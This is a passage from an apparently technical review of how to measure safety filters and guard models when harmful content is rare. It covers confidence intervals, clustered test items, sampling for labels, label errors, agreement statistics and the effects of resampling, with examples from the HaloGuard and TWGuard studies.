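The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because harmless items are plentiful, but it also has to be much lower. If a filter raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.1%, since a filter with that rate would produce the same result about 5% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would cut precision to about one half. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

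The textbook interval, the Wald interval, works badly here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so for 9 catches out of 10 it runs from 0.71 to 1.09. Recall can't exceed 1, and the lower limit is too optimistic. Anglin found that with fewer than 50 items and high true recall, Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly toward one half, gives 0.60 to 0.98. The Clopper–Pearson interval, used for the 0.56 to 0.998 above, contains the true value at least 95% of the time but is wider. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported such metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

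### Intervals for F1 and MCC

F1 is not a simple proportion, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. One solution is to leave out the true negatives and compute J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of the remaining items that are true positives. F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), so an interval for J converts into one for F1. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) compares four methods in simulations. With samples of 25, Wald intervals contained the true F1 between 90% and 93% of the time, while Wilson intervals did so about 95% of the time.

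The filter in the first section's example caught 80 of 100 harmful items and raised 120 false alarms in a sample of 10,000. Its F1 was 0.533, with an interval of 0.465–0.600 by the Wilson method. If harmful items were ten times rarer, the filter might catch 8 of 10 with 12 false alarms in a sample of the same size. F1 would still be 0.533, but the interval would widen to 0.33–0.73.

The bootstrap is a more general method. It draws items at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then computes the metric on that set. It repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With few harmful items this can fail badly. If a filter catches all 10 harmful items in a test set, every redrawn set also has a recall of 1, so the interval has no width, although a true recall of 0.7 would be compatible with the data. Anglin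 avoids this by adding one imaginary item to each cell of the confusion matrix before drawing. In simulations with 10% positives and 30 to 100 items, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage for F1, while the adjusted version almost always had about 95%.

Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) derive two confidence intervals for MCC from large-sample theory in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*. The simple one approximates MCC as a linear function of the four cell shares, which gives a symmetric interval. The other applies Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, and then converts the result back. This gives a lopsided interval, which is appropriate when the estimate is close to the maximum. They tested both on a million simulated samples per setting. The table shows how often each interval contained a true MCC of 0.8 when 10% of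 items were positive.

| Items | Expected positives | Simple interval | Fisher's z | Fisher's z with the textbook variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 90.6% | 96.0% | 57.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 57.7% |

The 94.1% in the first row makes Fisher's method look better than it is. It excludes the 11% of samples in which the method gave no interval, usually because the classifier made no mistakes and MCC was exactly 1. Itaya and colleagues didn't test prevalences below 10%, but the result probably depends on the number of positives. If so, the row with 50 positives would correspond to 50,000 random items at a prevalence of 0.1%.

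The last column uses the standard variance for correlations, 1/(n − 3), which assumes normally distributed data. Statistical software may well apply this formula to MCC because MCC is a correlation. For the filter with an MCC of 0.56, the formula gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.57, but the correct variance gives 0.49 to 0.62.

A stricter version of that filter had a higher F1 (0.540 against 0.533) but a lower MCC (0.535 against 0.560). These gaps are small compared with the intervals, but overlapping intervals alone don't show which filter is better. Both filters classify the same items and share many of their errors, so the difference between their scores can be less uncertain than either score. Itaya and colleagues therefore give intervals for the difference itself. They applied one to a published program that finds a type of regulatory DNA, tested on 200 positive and 200 negative sequences.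 Its developers had reported an improvement over earlier programs. In almost every scenario that Itaya and colleagues considered for how the programs' errors overlapped, the difference in MCC was not statistically significant.

Lovell and colleagues instead calculate the full distribution of results that a classifier could get on a future test set. They start from a prior belief about recall, update it with the test results, and compute the probability of each possible number of harmful items caught. If every recall is treated as equally likely beforehand, the filter that caught 9 of 10 harmful items has a 26% chance of catching all of the next 10 and a 26% chance of catching 7 or fewer. Combining this with the same calculation for false alarms gives the distribution of MCC or any other metric. They conclude that this uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers that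 researchers compete over.

### Items that share a user, conversation or template

All these intervals assume that the items are independent, but test sets for filters often break this assumption. A test set might include 50 messages from one user, or one jailbreak template wrapped around 50 different questions. A filter will probably catch all 50 of those questions if it recognises the template and miss most of them if it doesn't.

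Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is about 1 + ρ(B − 1) for groups of B items, where ρ is the correlation between the filter's results on two items in the same group. A set of 1,000 harmful prompts built from 20 templates, with 50 prompts each, has a design effect of 5.9 if ρ is 0.1. It then gives about as much information as 170 independent prompts, or about 39 if ρ is 0.5.

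*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives intervals for F1, MCC and similar metrics that allow for any pattern of dependence within groups. The method adds up the four confusion-matrix counts in each group and estimates the uncertainty from how much the totals vary between groups. In one simulation, which comes close to the conditions of a safety filter, positives made up 1% of items, recall and specificity were both 0.7, each group held 100 to 300 items, and all items within a group were strongly correlated.

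| Groups | Coverage for F1, ignoring groups | Coverage for F1, allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.2% | 46.9% |
| 50 | 15.1% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 15.2% | 70.0% |
| 200 | 16.0% | 81.7% |

The improved intervals contain the true value much more often, but still well under 95% of the time, even with 200 groups and roughly 40,000 items. The correlation in these simulations was very high (0.8), and real conversations are probably less alike. When only neighbouring items were similar and the correlation was 0.5, ordinary intervals for F1 reached 92.1% coverage with 200 groups. Items made from templates seem closer to the high-correlation case than items from ordinary users.

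Allowing for groups in the data can reverse a conclusion. Hong and colleagues tested a classifier that recognises physical activities from phone sensors, using many recordings from each of 25 people. They estimated its F1, averaged over the activities, at 0.774 and tested whether this was significantly above a benchmark of 0.755. Treating the recordings as independent gave a p-value below 0.001. Allowing for correlation between recordings from the same person gave 0.181, which is no real evidence that the classifier beats the benchmark.

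Researchers who prefer the bootstrap can resample whole users or templates first, then resample items within each. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts per person, this method, with imaginary items added, reached 94.7% coverage, compared with 91.7% when people were resampled but all their texts were kept. Anglin also recommends keeping each person's texts out of the test data if any of them are in the training data, when the classifier will be used on new people. The same applies to jailbreak templates.

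### Labelling more of the high scorers

Developers can label a larger share of the items most likely to be harmful, instead of a random sample, as long as they know each item's chance of selection and correct for it afterwards. In an ordinary enriched collection, by contrast, nobody knows how the share of harmful items relates to real traffic.

In the example below, a filter has scored a million items, and the developer can afford to label 3,000 of them. A random sample of that size would contain about three harmful items, so the developer divides the items into three groups by score and labels 1,000 from each.

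| Group | Items | Labelled | Harmful items found | Items each label represents | Estimated harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 18,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| Far below the threshold | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 0 |

The estimated precision is 0.40, the estimated recall is 800 / 980 = 0.82, and F1 is 0.54. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation of identifying a rare topic in which sampling by score made the recall estimates vary less. With 60 items drawn from each tenth of the score range, their spread was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

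The weights have to be applied to the counts, not to the F1 scores. The central bank study defines its weighted F1 as the sum of each tenth's F1 score multiplied by its weight, which can give a badly wrong estimate. In the table, the flagged group has an F1 of 0.57 but makes up only 0.2% of items, and the other groups contain no true positives, so the weighted average of the F1 scores would be about 0.001.

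Importance sampling takes this further by giving each item its own chance of selection. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) uses it to estimate F-scores for image classifiers when positives are 0.1% of the data or less. It builds on Sawade and colleagues' formula for the selection probabilities that minimise the error in the F1 estimate. For an unflagged item, the ideal probability is proportional to the square root of its chance of being positive, so an unflagged item that is 100 times less likely to be harmful than another should be selected only 10 times less often.

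Nobody knows these chances in advance, and raw classifier scores are often poor estimates of them. Poms and colleagues therefore label a small batch, use it to recalibrate the scores, choose the next batch with the improved scores, and repeat. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than the alternatives, and with 100 labels it could estimate F1 with a variance of 0.005. That's impressive for a rare class, but it still means an interval of about ±0.14. They also found that labels chosen for one model worked well for evaluating other models trained for the same task, so comparing several filters should take fewer labels.

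Sampling too heavily from high-scoring items makes the estimate less precise, because harmful items with low scores are then rarely selected and get very large weights when they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates the daily share of views that go to policy-violating content. The system selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by a further 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did. In production, the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample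 by 6 to 11 times.

Researchers disagree about how best to choose which items to label. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes sampling by groups as less effective than importance sampling. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports better results from Poisson sampling, which decides at random, separately for each item, whether to label it. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide items into groups and use importance sampling within each group. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, this combination used 100 labels to estimate the error rate with about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling. On a breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, while the combination did better.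 But on two other data sets, importance sampling alone beat the combination. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated the overall error rate, so these gains may not carry over to recall.

### Why missed harm far below the threshold is hard to count

The developer labelled 1,000 items from the group far below the threshold, which holds 98% of all items, and found none harmful. Up to about 0.3% of the group, or 2,900 items, could still be harmful, and at that upper limit the filter's recall would be about 0.2 instead of 0.82. If the developer had found a single harmful item there, it would have counted as 980, and the estimated recall would have dropped to 0.41. To show that the group contains fewer than 100 harmful items, the developer would have to label about 29,000 items and find none harmful.

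Better sampling formulas can't solve this, because they rely on scores to locate harmful items, and scores fail to identify these ones. Poms and colleagues avoid most of the labelling by sampling only from the highest-scoring items, widening the range as they collect more labels. They accept that this may undercount missed positives, but found that the bias was small compared with the reduction in noise. That may be a reasonable trade-off for photographs of rare animals, but it's riskier for a safety filter, because people who want to get harmful requests through look for wording that scores low.

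A developer can improve the estimate with information that the filter doesn't use. A second classifier, user reports or a search for known attack phrases could split the low-scoring items into a small suspicious group and a large unsuspicious one. The large group will still contain some harmful items, so it would be more honest to report recall among items above a stated score, along with an upper limit on the harmful content below it.

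### What wrong labels do to a rare class

Errors in the labels would matter even with perfect sampling. Suppose annotators label a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful. They recognise every harmful item but also mark 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. That adds 4,995 wrong labels, so about 83% of the items labelled harmful are harmless. A perfect filter would flag only the 1,000 truly harmful items, so its measured recall would be 1,000 / 5,995, or 17%.

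| Harmless items wrongly marked harmful | Share of harmful labels that are wrong | Measured recall of a perfect filter | Measured F1 | Measured MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.5% | 83% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The opposite mistake, overlooking harmful items, is much less damaging. If annotators missed 10% of the harmful items but made no other errors, the perfect filter would appear to raise 100 false alarms, and its measured precision would be 0.90. For this reason, when Dobi and colleagues tune the language model that labels Pinterest's samples, they mainly try to avoid false positives.

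If the annotators' error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a prevalence estimate:

True prevalence = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless items that annotators mark as harmful, and r is the share of harmful items that they recognise. In the example, the labelled share is 0.5995%, and the formula returns the correct 0.1%. The result is very sensitive to f, though. If the developer believed f was 0.4%, the formula would return 0.2%, and at 0.6% it would return a value slightly below zero. Measuring an f of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 harmless items with trustworthy labels. The formula also doesn't identify which labels are wrong, which a developer needs to know to measure recall correctly.

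If three people labelled each item independently with the same 0.5% error rate, a majority vote would wrongly mark only about 75 of the 999,000 harmless items. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real annotators tend to mislabel the same borderline items. Dobi and colleagues report that wrong positive labels at Pinterest are rarely for plainly harmless content and usually for content close to the policy's line. It's cheaper to have experts recheck only the items labelled harmful, about 6,000 in the example, since wrong labels among them do nearly all the damage to the estimate.

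### HaloGuard's audit of its own errors

An audit in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) suggests that label errors also affect test sets with a large share of harmful items. Astroware AI's HaloGuard is a family of open guard models for prompts. Its developers wrote a detailed policy, which they call a constitution, and generated the training data from it. They then reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with the labels of their English benchmark, and decided whether the model's classification contradicted the policy, the label was wrong, or the case was too ambiguous to settle.

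The developers judged 731 of the cases (51.5%) to be wrong labels, 648 (45.6%) to be real errors by the model, and 41 to be ambiguous. They blamed the label for 77% of apparent misses but only 3% of apparent false alarms. The benchmark had labelled requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953. Its false-positive rate fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, mostly because relabelling increased the number of harmless items.

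These examples look like labelling mistakes, and the developers deserve some credit for accepting almost all of the false alarms as their model's fault. But they were judging their own model's errors against their own policy. A benchmark's annotators followed different rules, so a "wrong" label may only show that the two policies differ. Someone who wants to block insulting jokes would count some of those misses as real errors.

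The audit also covered only disagreements. When a model and a label are wrong in the same way, the item counts as a success and nobody reviews it. The developers call their corrected scores a conservative lower bound because they had not reviewed every failure, but this overlooks the errors counted as successes. If a filter and the annotators are each wrong on 10% of items, independently, they disagree on 18%. Correcting the labels on those items gives the filter a measured error rate of 9%, when the true rate is 10%. The gap is larger if the filter and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. A stronger audit would also review a random sample of agreements, hide the model's decisions from the reviewers, and rescore competing filters with the corrected labels.

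### Why agreement statistics fall when harm is rare

Researchers often check labels by having two people label the same items and reporting Cohen's kappa. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which two people would agree if each kept their usual rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. When almost everything is harmless, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements bring the observed agreement most of the way down from 1 to the chance level.

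The table assumes two annotators with constant skill. Each labels 90% of harmful items and 1% of harmless items as harmful, and their errors are independent.

| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 50.4% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 96.4% | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

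Observed agreement rises while kappa falls sharply, for the same reason as with a filter's scores. When two annotators use the "harmful" label equally often, kappa equals the MCC between their labels. Positive agreement has the same formula as F1, with one annotator's labels treated as the filter's predictions. Anglin recommends reporting it together with negative agreement, which is 0.99 in the last row, so the annotators almost always agree about which items are harmless.

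A low kappa on a natural sample therefore shows that the annotators' "harmful" labels are unreliable there, but not that the annotators are careless, since these two would get 0.80 on a balanced set. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 92% of the items each annotator marks as harmful are harmless. Developers who measure agreement on an enriched collection and then use the same annotators on random traffic won't see this problem in their kappa.

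## What does resampling the rare class do to a filter and its scores?

Harmful examples are as scarce in training data as in test data. A classifier trained on 999 harmless texts for every harmful one can learn to flag almost nothing, so developers often resample the training set, changing its class mix by repeating, removing or generating items. This usually makes the filter catch more harmful items but also raise more false alarms. In most experiments, lowering the threshold of a classifier trained on the original data gives about the same decisions and keeps its probabilities accurate. Resampling has worked better with weak classifiers and with training sets that contain only a few dozen harmful examples.

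### What each method changes in training

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce the total loss over all training items. The usual loss for one item is −ln t, where t is the probability the classifier gives the item's correct label. If nearly all items are harmless, the classifier can make the total small by giving every item a low probability of harm.

| Method | What the developer does | Effect on training |
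|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | Discards harmless items at random | Harmless items count for less, and the classifier has less to learn from |
| Random oversampling | Repeats harmful items | Each harmful item counts several times, and the classifier may memorise it |
| SMOTE | Adds invented harmful items that lie between real ones | Harmful items count for more, but some of them are artificial |
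| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on harmful items by a constant | Same total loss as repeating each item that many times |
| Focal loss | Multiplies each item's loss by (1 − t)^γ | Items that the classifier already gets right count for less, whatever their class |

In *SMOTE*, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) proposed the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) as an alternative to repeating examples. SMOTE takes a harmful item a, picks one of its nearest harmful neighbours b (usually from the nearest five), and places a new item at a + λ(b − a), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

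SMOTE needs numerical data because it creates new examples between existing ones. It can pick a plausible blood pressure between those of two patients, but it can't pick a text between two threats. Developers can apply SMOTE to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts, and train a simple classifier on the result. For a guard model that reads the text itself, they have to repeat prompts or write new ones. Most evidence on SMOTE comes from much simpler data than embeddings. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that half of the data sets with a stated size had nine or fewer features. They warn against extending the published claims to data with many features.

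Unlike the other methods, focal loss weights each item by how poorly the model currently predicts it. With γ = 2, an item whose correct label already has a probability of 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, while one at 0.1 keeps 81%. Most harmless texts are easy, so they soon count for little. Focal loss also pulls scores toward 0.5. For an item with a 10% chance of being harmful, the score that minimises the average focal loss is about 0.31. An item with a 50% chance still gets 0.5, so in the ideal case focal loss alone doesn't change any decision at a threshold of 0.5.

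### How the predicted probabilities shift

Mishra and colleagues ended up using different remedies for imbalance across their five classifiers. In their collection of responses, 3.66% of items were harmful, and resampling raised this to 20%. The effect on a classifier's scores can be worked out with a short calculation.

Suppose that items with certain features have a probability s of being harmful, and that the developer keeps every harmful item but only a random share β of the harmless ones. Of these items, a share s are harmful and stay, and a share β(1 − s) are harmless and stay. The probability of harm in the new training set is therefore

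s′ = s / [s + β(1 − s)]

In terms of odds, this becomes

s′ / (1 − s′) = k × s / (1 − s), where k = 1/β

Undersampling multiplies the odds of every item by the same factor. Going from 3.66% to 20% raises the overall odds from 0.038 to 0.25, so k is 6.58 and the developer keeps about 15% of the harmless items. Solving for s gives the correction:

s = s′ / [s′ + k(1 − s′)]

A score of 0.50 from the resampled classifier corresponds to a true probability of 1 / (1 + 6.58), or about 0.13. The table gives the correction for this case and for two cases with heavier resampling.

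| Score after resampling | True probability, 3.66% raised to 20% | 3.66% raised to 50% | 0.1% raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

Repeating every harmful item k times, or giving harmful items a class weight of k, multiplies the odds by k, so the same correction applies. The correction can also adjust scores to the prevalence in real traffic, if the harmful and harmless items there resemble those in training. It fails if the developer discards harmless items selectively. For example, keeping all the hard negatives but few easy texts changes the odds by a different factor for each kind of item.

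### Moving the threshold instead

Resampling multiplies all the odds by the same number, so in the ideal case it leaves the ranking of items unchanged. The example below has 10,000 responses in four groups, and 366 of the responses are harmful.

| Items | Harmful items | Probability of harm | Score after undersampling to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
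| 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 8,700 | 36 | 0.004 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the original classifier flags only the top group. The resampled one flags the top two, which raises recall from 0.66 to 0.82 and the false-positive rate from 1.7% to 4.2%. The original classifier flags the same content when its threshold is lowered to 0.13.

Whether the change looks like progress depends on the metric. F1 falls from 0.63 to 0.56 and MCC from 0.61 to 0.57, but the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The G-mean is the most common metric in studies of SMOTE, reported by 41 of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined. Like informedness, it leaves out precision, so it tends to reward any method that makes a classifier flag more items.

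Resampling also implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for calibrated scores is 1 / (1 + c), so a developer who resamples from 3.66% to 20% and keeps the threshold at 0.5 is treating a miss as 6.58 times as bad. Balancing the classes fully weights errors the same way as balanced accuracy, which puts an extreme weight on misses when harmful content is rare. It's simpler to choose c directly and set the threshold to match.

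This equivalence has limits, because a real classifier trained on less data may rank items worse, and one too simple to fit every group well will fit different groups depending on the class mix. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, object to moving the threshold when the training mix is artificial, because the classifier may already have learned wrong associations. They train a model on 679 lung nodules, about half of them malignant, and it misclassifies roughly a quarter of the benign ones. Screening with it would call back almost a quarter of healthy people. They instead modify the loss to divide the probability of each label by the model's overall probability of that label, so that training accounts for the true prevalence.

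### Evidence from medical and other tabular data

Most controlled experiments favour adjusting the threshold over resampling. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression. In one test, the models predicted which of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours had a malignant one (20% did). Models trained on the original data had a recall of about 30% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 0.5. Either reducing the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, or resampling and keeping the threshold at 0.5 raised recall to 69–75% and lowered specificity to 74–78%. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

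The simulations closely match the odds formula, which predicts that full balancing will raise the log odds by ln 99 = 4.6 when 1% of patients have the disease and by ln 9 = 2.2 when 10% do. The measured overestimates were at least 4.5 and 2.1. Adjusting the models' intercepts removed nearly all of this error. Undersampling also discarded most of the data. From 2,500 patients at a prevalence of 1%, it kept only about 25 with the disease and 25 without it, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors then often failed to reach a stable solution.

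In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended this to ten real medical data sets with 605,842 patients and several kinds of model. They invited the developers of published models to retrain them and change only the class mix. No method consistently improved AUROC, which typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

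Intharah and colleagues ran their own comparison of SMOTE with no resampling, using six kinds of classifier on 106 data sets.

| Metric | Share of 636 comparisons in which SMOTE scored higher |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| Average precision | 34.3% |

SMOTE did well on the metrics that depend on a threshold, but it improved AUROC no more than about half the time. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 comparisons. With the two strongest kinds of classifier, tuning the threshold raised the G-mean by about 0.04 more than SMOTE did.

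The older literature is much more favourable. Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a method ranked it best overall, but about half of the studies they reviewed had chosen settings by looking at results on the evaluation data. In a more independent 2019 benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets, SMOTE also raised AUROC, from 0.857 to 0.900 for one type of classifier. In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) offer two explanations for such results, namely weak classifiers and settings chosen with knowledge of the test results. SMOTE helped every classifier they tested when they chose settings that way themselves. With separate validation data, it still helped the weaker classifiers but not the two strongest. The table shows the classifiers' average F1 on 73 data sets under this fairer procedure.

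| Classifier | Original data, threshold 0.5 | Original data, tuned threshold | Random oversampling, threshold 0.5 | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.398 | 0.411 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.525 | 0.529 |

XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees and are among the strongest classifiers for tabular data. For them, comparing only the first and last columns would suggest that SMOTE adds about 0.08, but tuning the threshold gives slightly more. The neural network is an exception because SMOTE also improved its ranking of items, raising its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.80. Elor and Averbuch-Elor leave the reason open. They still recommend oversampling for weak classifiers and for systems whose threshold nobody can change, which would include a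 filter that returns only a label.

A guard model is also a neural network, but it starts with extensive knowledge of language, so it's hard to say which row it resembles. Research on image recognition gives some indirect evidence. Intharah and colleagues describe a study in which networks learned best from the natural class mix. The researchers then retrained only the final classifying layer on balanced data.

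### Repairing the probabilities

A developer who has already resampled can usually recover accurate probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency when items are grouped into bins by predicted probability. The results were averaged over five data sets and two types of classifier.

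| Training | Expected calibration error | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.511 |

Undersampling gave the best F1 but by far the worst calibration. Applying Platt scaling after SMOTE made calibration better than it was without SMOTE. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities, using separate data with the original class mix. Liu didn't list a result for Platt scaling without SMOTE, which might have calibrated the scores just as well. Platt scaling reduced F1 after SMOTE because it lowered the scores while the threshold stayed at 0.5.

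The odds formula worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE. Liu explains that SMOTE changes both how common the harmful class is and what it looks like, so there is no single factor k to undo and the developer has to fit a correction to data.

Liu's explanation of the worst result is less convincing. On a data set with only 34 positives among 2,417 items, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a random balanced subset of the same size gave 0.397. But a random balanced subset is also undersampled, so it shifts the probabilities in the same way. A subset of that size with the original class mix would have been a better control, though it would have contained hardly any positives.

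Recalibration may not always be enough. Intharah and colleagues cite other researchers' simulations in which it couldn't fully repair some models. And if resampling hasn't improved the ranking, resampling and then recalibrating is no better than training on the original data.

### Toxic and abusive text

The strongest case for oversampling text comes from *A little goes a long way* (Juuti, Gröndahl and colleagues, 2020). They trained classifiers to detect threats using 7,980 Wikipedia comments, of which only 25 were threats, and tested them on about 64,000 comments with 211 threats. BERT, an early pretrained language model, flagged nothing in any of 30 runs. Repeating each threat 20 times in the training data raised BERT's recall to 0.36, with a precision of 0.49.

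| BERT's training data | Precision | Recall | F1, average of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 threats | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 25 threats, 20 copies each | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a random harmless sentence in each added copy | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Full data, 478 threats | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The averages make the filters look better than they are, because F1 for the harmless class is 1.00 in every row. Copying 25 comments still produced a large gain for threats alone, raising F1 from 0 to about 0.41. BERT's initial recall of zero could mean that it had learned nothing, or that it had ranked the threats fairly well but given them probabilities below the 0.5 threshold. Copying doesn't work for every classifier, since it left the recall of two simpler ones below 0.1. Adding new threats written by GPT-2, an early text generator, raised BERT's recall above what it got from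 the full data.

The gains seem to shrink when there are more harmful examples. Silva, Cerri and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Data Augmentation on the Hate Speech Detection*, tried oversampling, undersampling and two ways of rewriting text on four Portuguese data sets, with classifiers based on a Portuguese version of BERT. The classifiers improved significantly on only one data set.

*Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports a more positive result for simple classifiers trained on one collection of tweets and tested on another. Balancing the training data with SMOTE raised recall and F1 for all of them, and precision for three. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, so a rise in both suggests that those three ranked items better after resampling. This fits Elor and Averbuch-Elor's finding that weak classifiers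 benefit most.

Making the class mix more uneven can also affect a filter. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) added copies of harmless German texts to move the ratio of harmless to hateful from 4:1 to 7:1, and performance on the hateful class was significantly lower. The odds formula predicts lower recall here, because the copies divide every item's odds of being hateful by 7/4.

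### Copies on both sides of the split

Resampling the test data, rather than the training data, leaves the filter unchanged but changes the prevalence, which affects precision, F1 and MCC. Repeating harmful test items also makes a result look more certain than it is, because the copies add no new information. Copying each item ten times turns 9 catches out of 10 into 90 out of 100, which narrows the apparent 95% interval for recall from 0.56–0.998 to 0.82–0.95.

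A worse error is to resample before splitting the data. Suppose a developer includes every harmful text twice and then assigns 80% of all items at random to training and 20% to testing. For each harmful item in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other copy is in the training set. With ten copies of each text, the chance that at least one other copy is in training is over 99.999%. The test then measures whether the filter has memorized texts from training. This problem, called leakage, can make a filter with poor recall on new texts look almost perfect. SMOTE causes the same problem, because it places invented training items close to real test items.

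Leakage from resampling before splitting the data is common. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied resampling to practical problems and estimate that 37% of such papers make this mistake, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. They also cite a review of research on predicting premature births, in which more than 20 studies had near-perfect scores that fell sharply once the data were split first. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete question how models are validated in research on abusive text, where published results look far better than the platforms' limited success with automatic detection.

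It is safe to split the data first and then resample only the training part, repeating both steps in each round of cross-validation. For generated text, the split should keep all versions of the same original together, because a paraphrase can leak nearly as much information between the training and test sets as an exact copy.

### The TWGuard experiment

One experiment on a current guard model seems to show that balancing the training data makes the model worse. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, to the Chinese used in Taiwan. They trained their main version on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them harmful, and a comparison version on 2,336 prompts, half of them harmful. They tested both on 665 prompts, 133 (20%) of them harmful.

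| | Trained at 7.18% harmful | Trained at 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 16,267 | 2,336 |
| Precision | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| Recall | 0.940 | 0.962 |
| False-positive rate | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| Average precision | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| F1 recomputed at 0.1% prevalence | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| MCC recomputed at 0.1% prevalence | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The two versions have almost equal F1 scores on the test set. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful, the main version would have a far higher F1 and MCC at the published rates, because its false-positive rate is less than a quarter of the other's. Chu and colleagues also consider false alarms the most important practical difference, and suggest that a natural class mix keeps the model from calling too many prompts unsafe.

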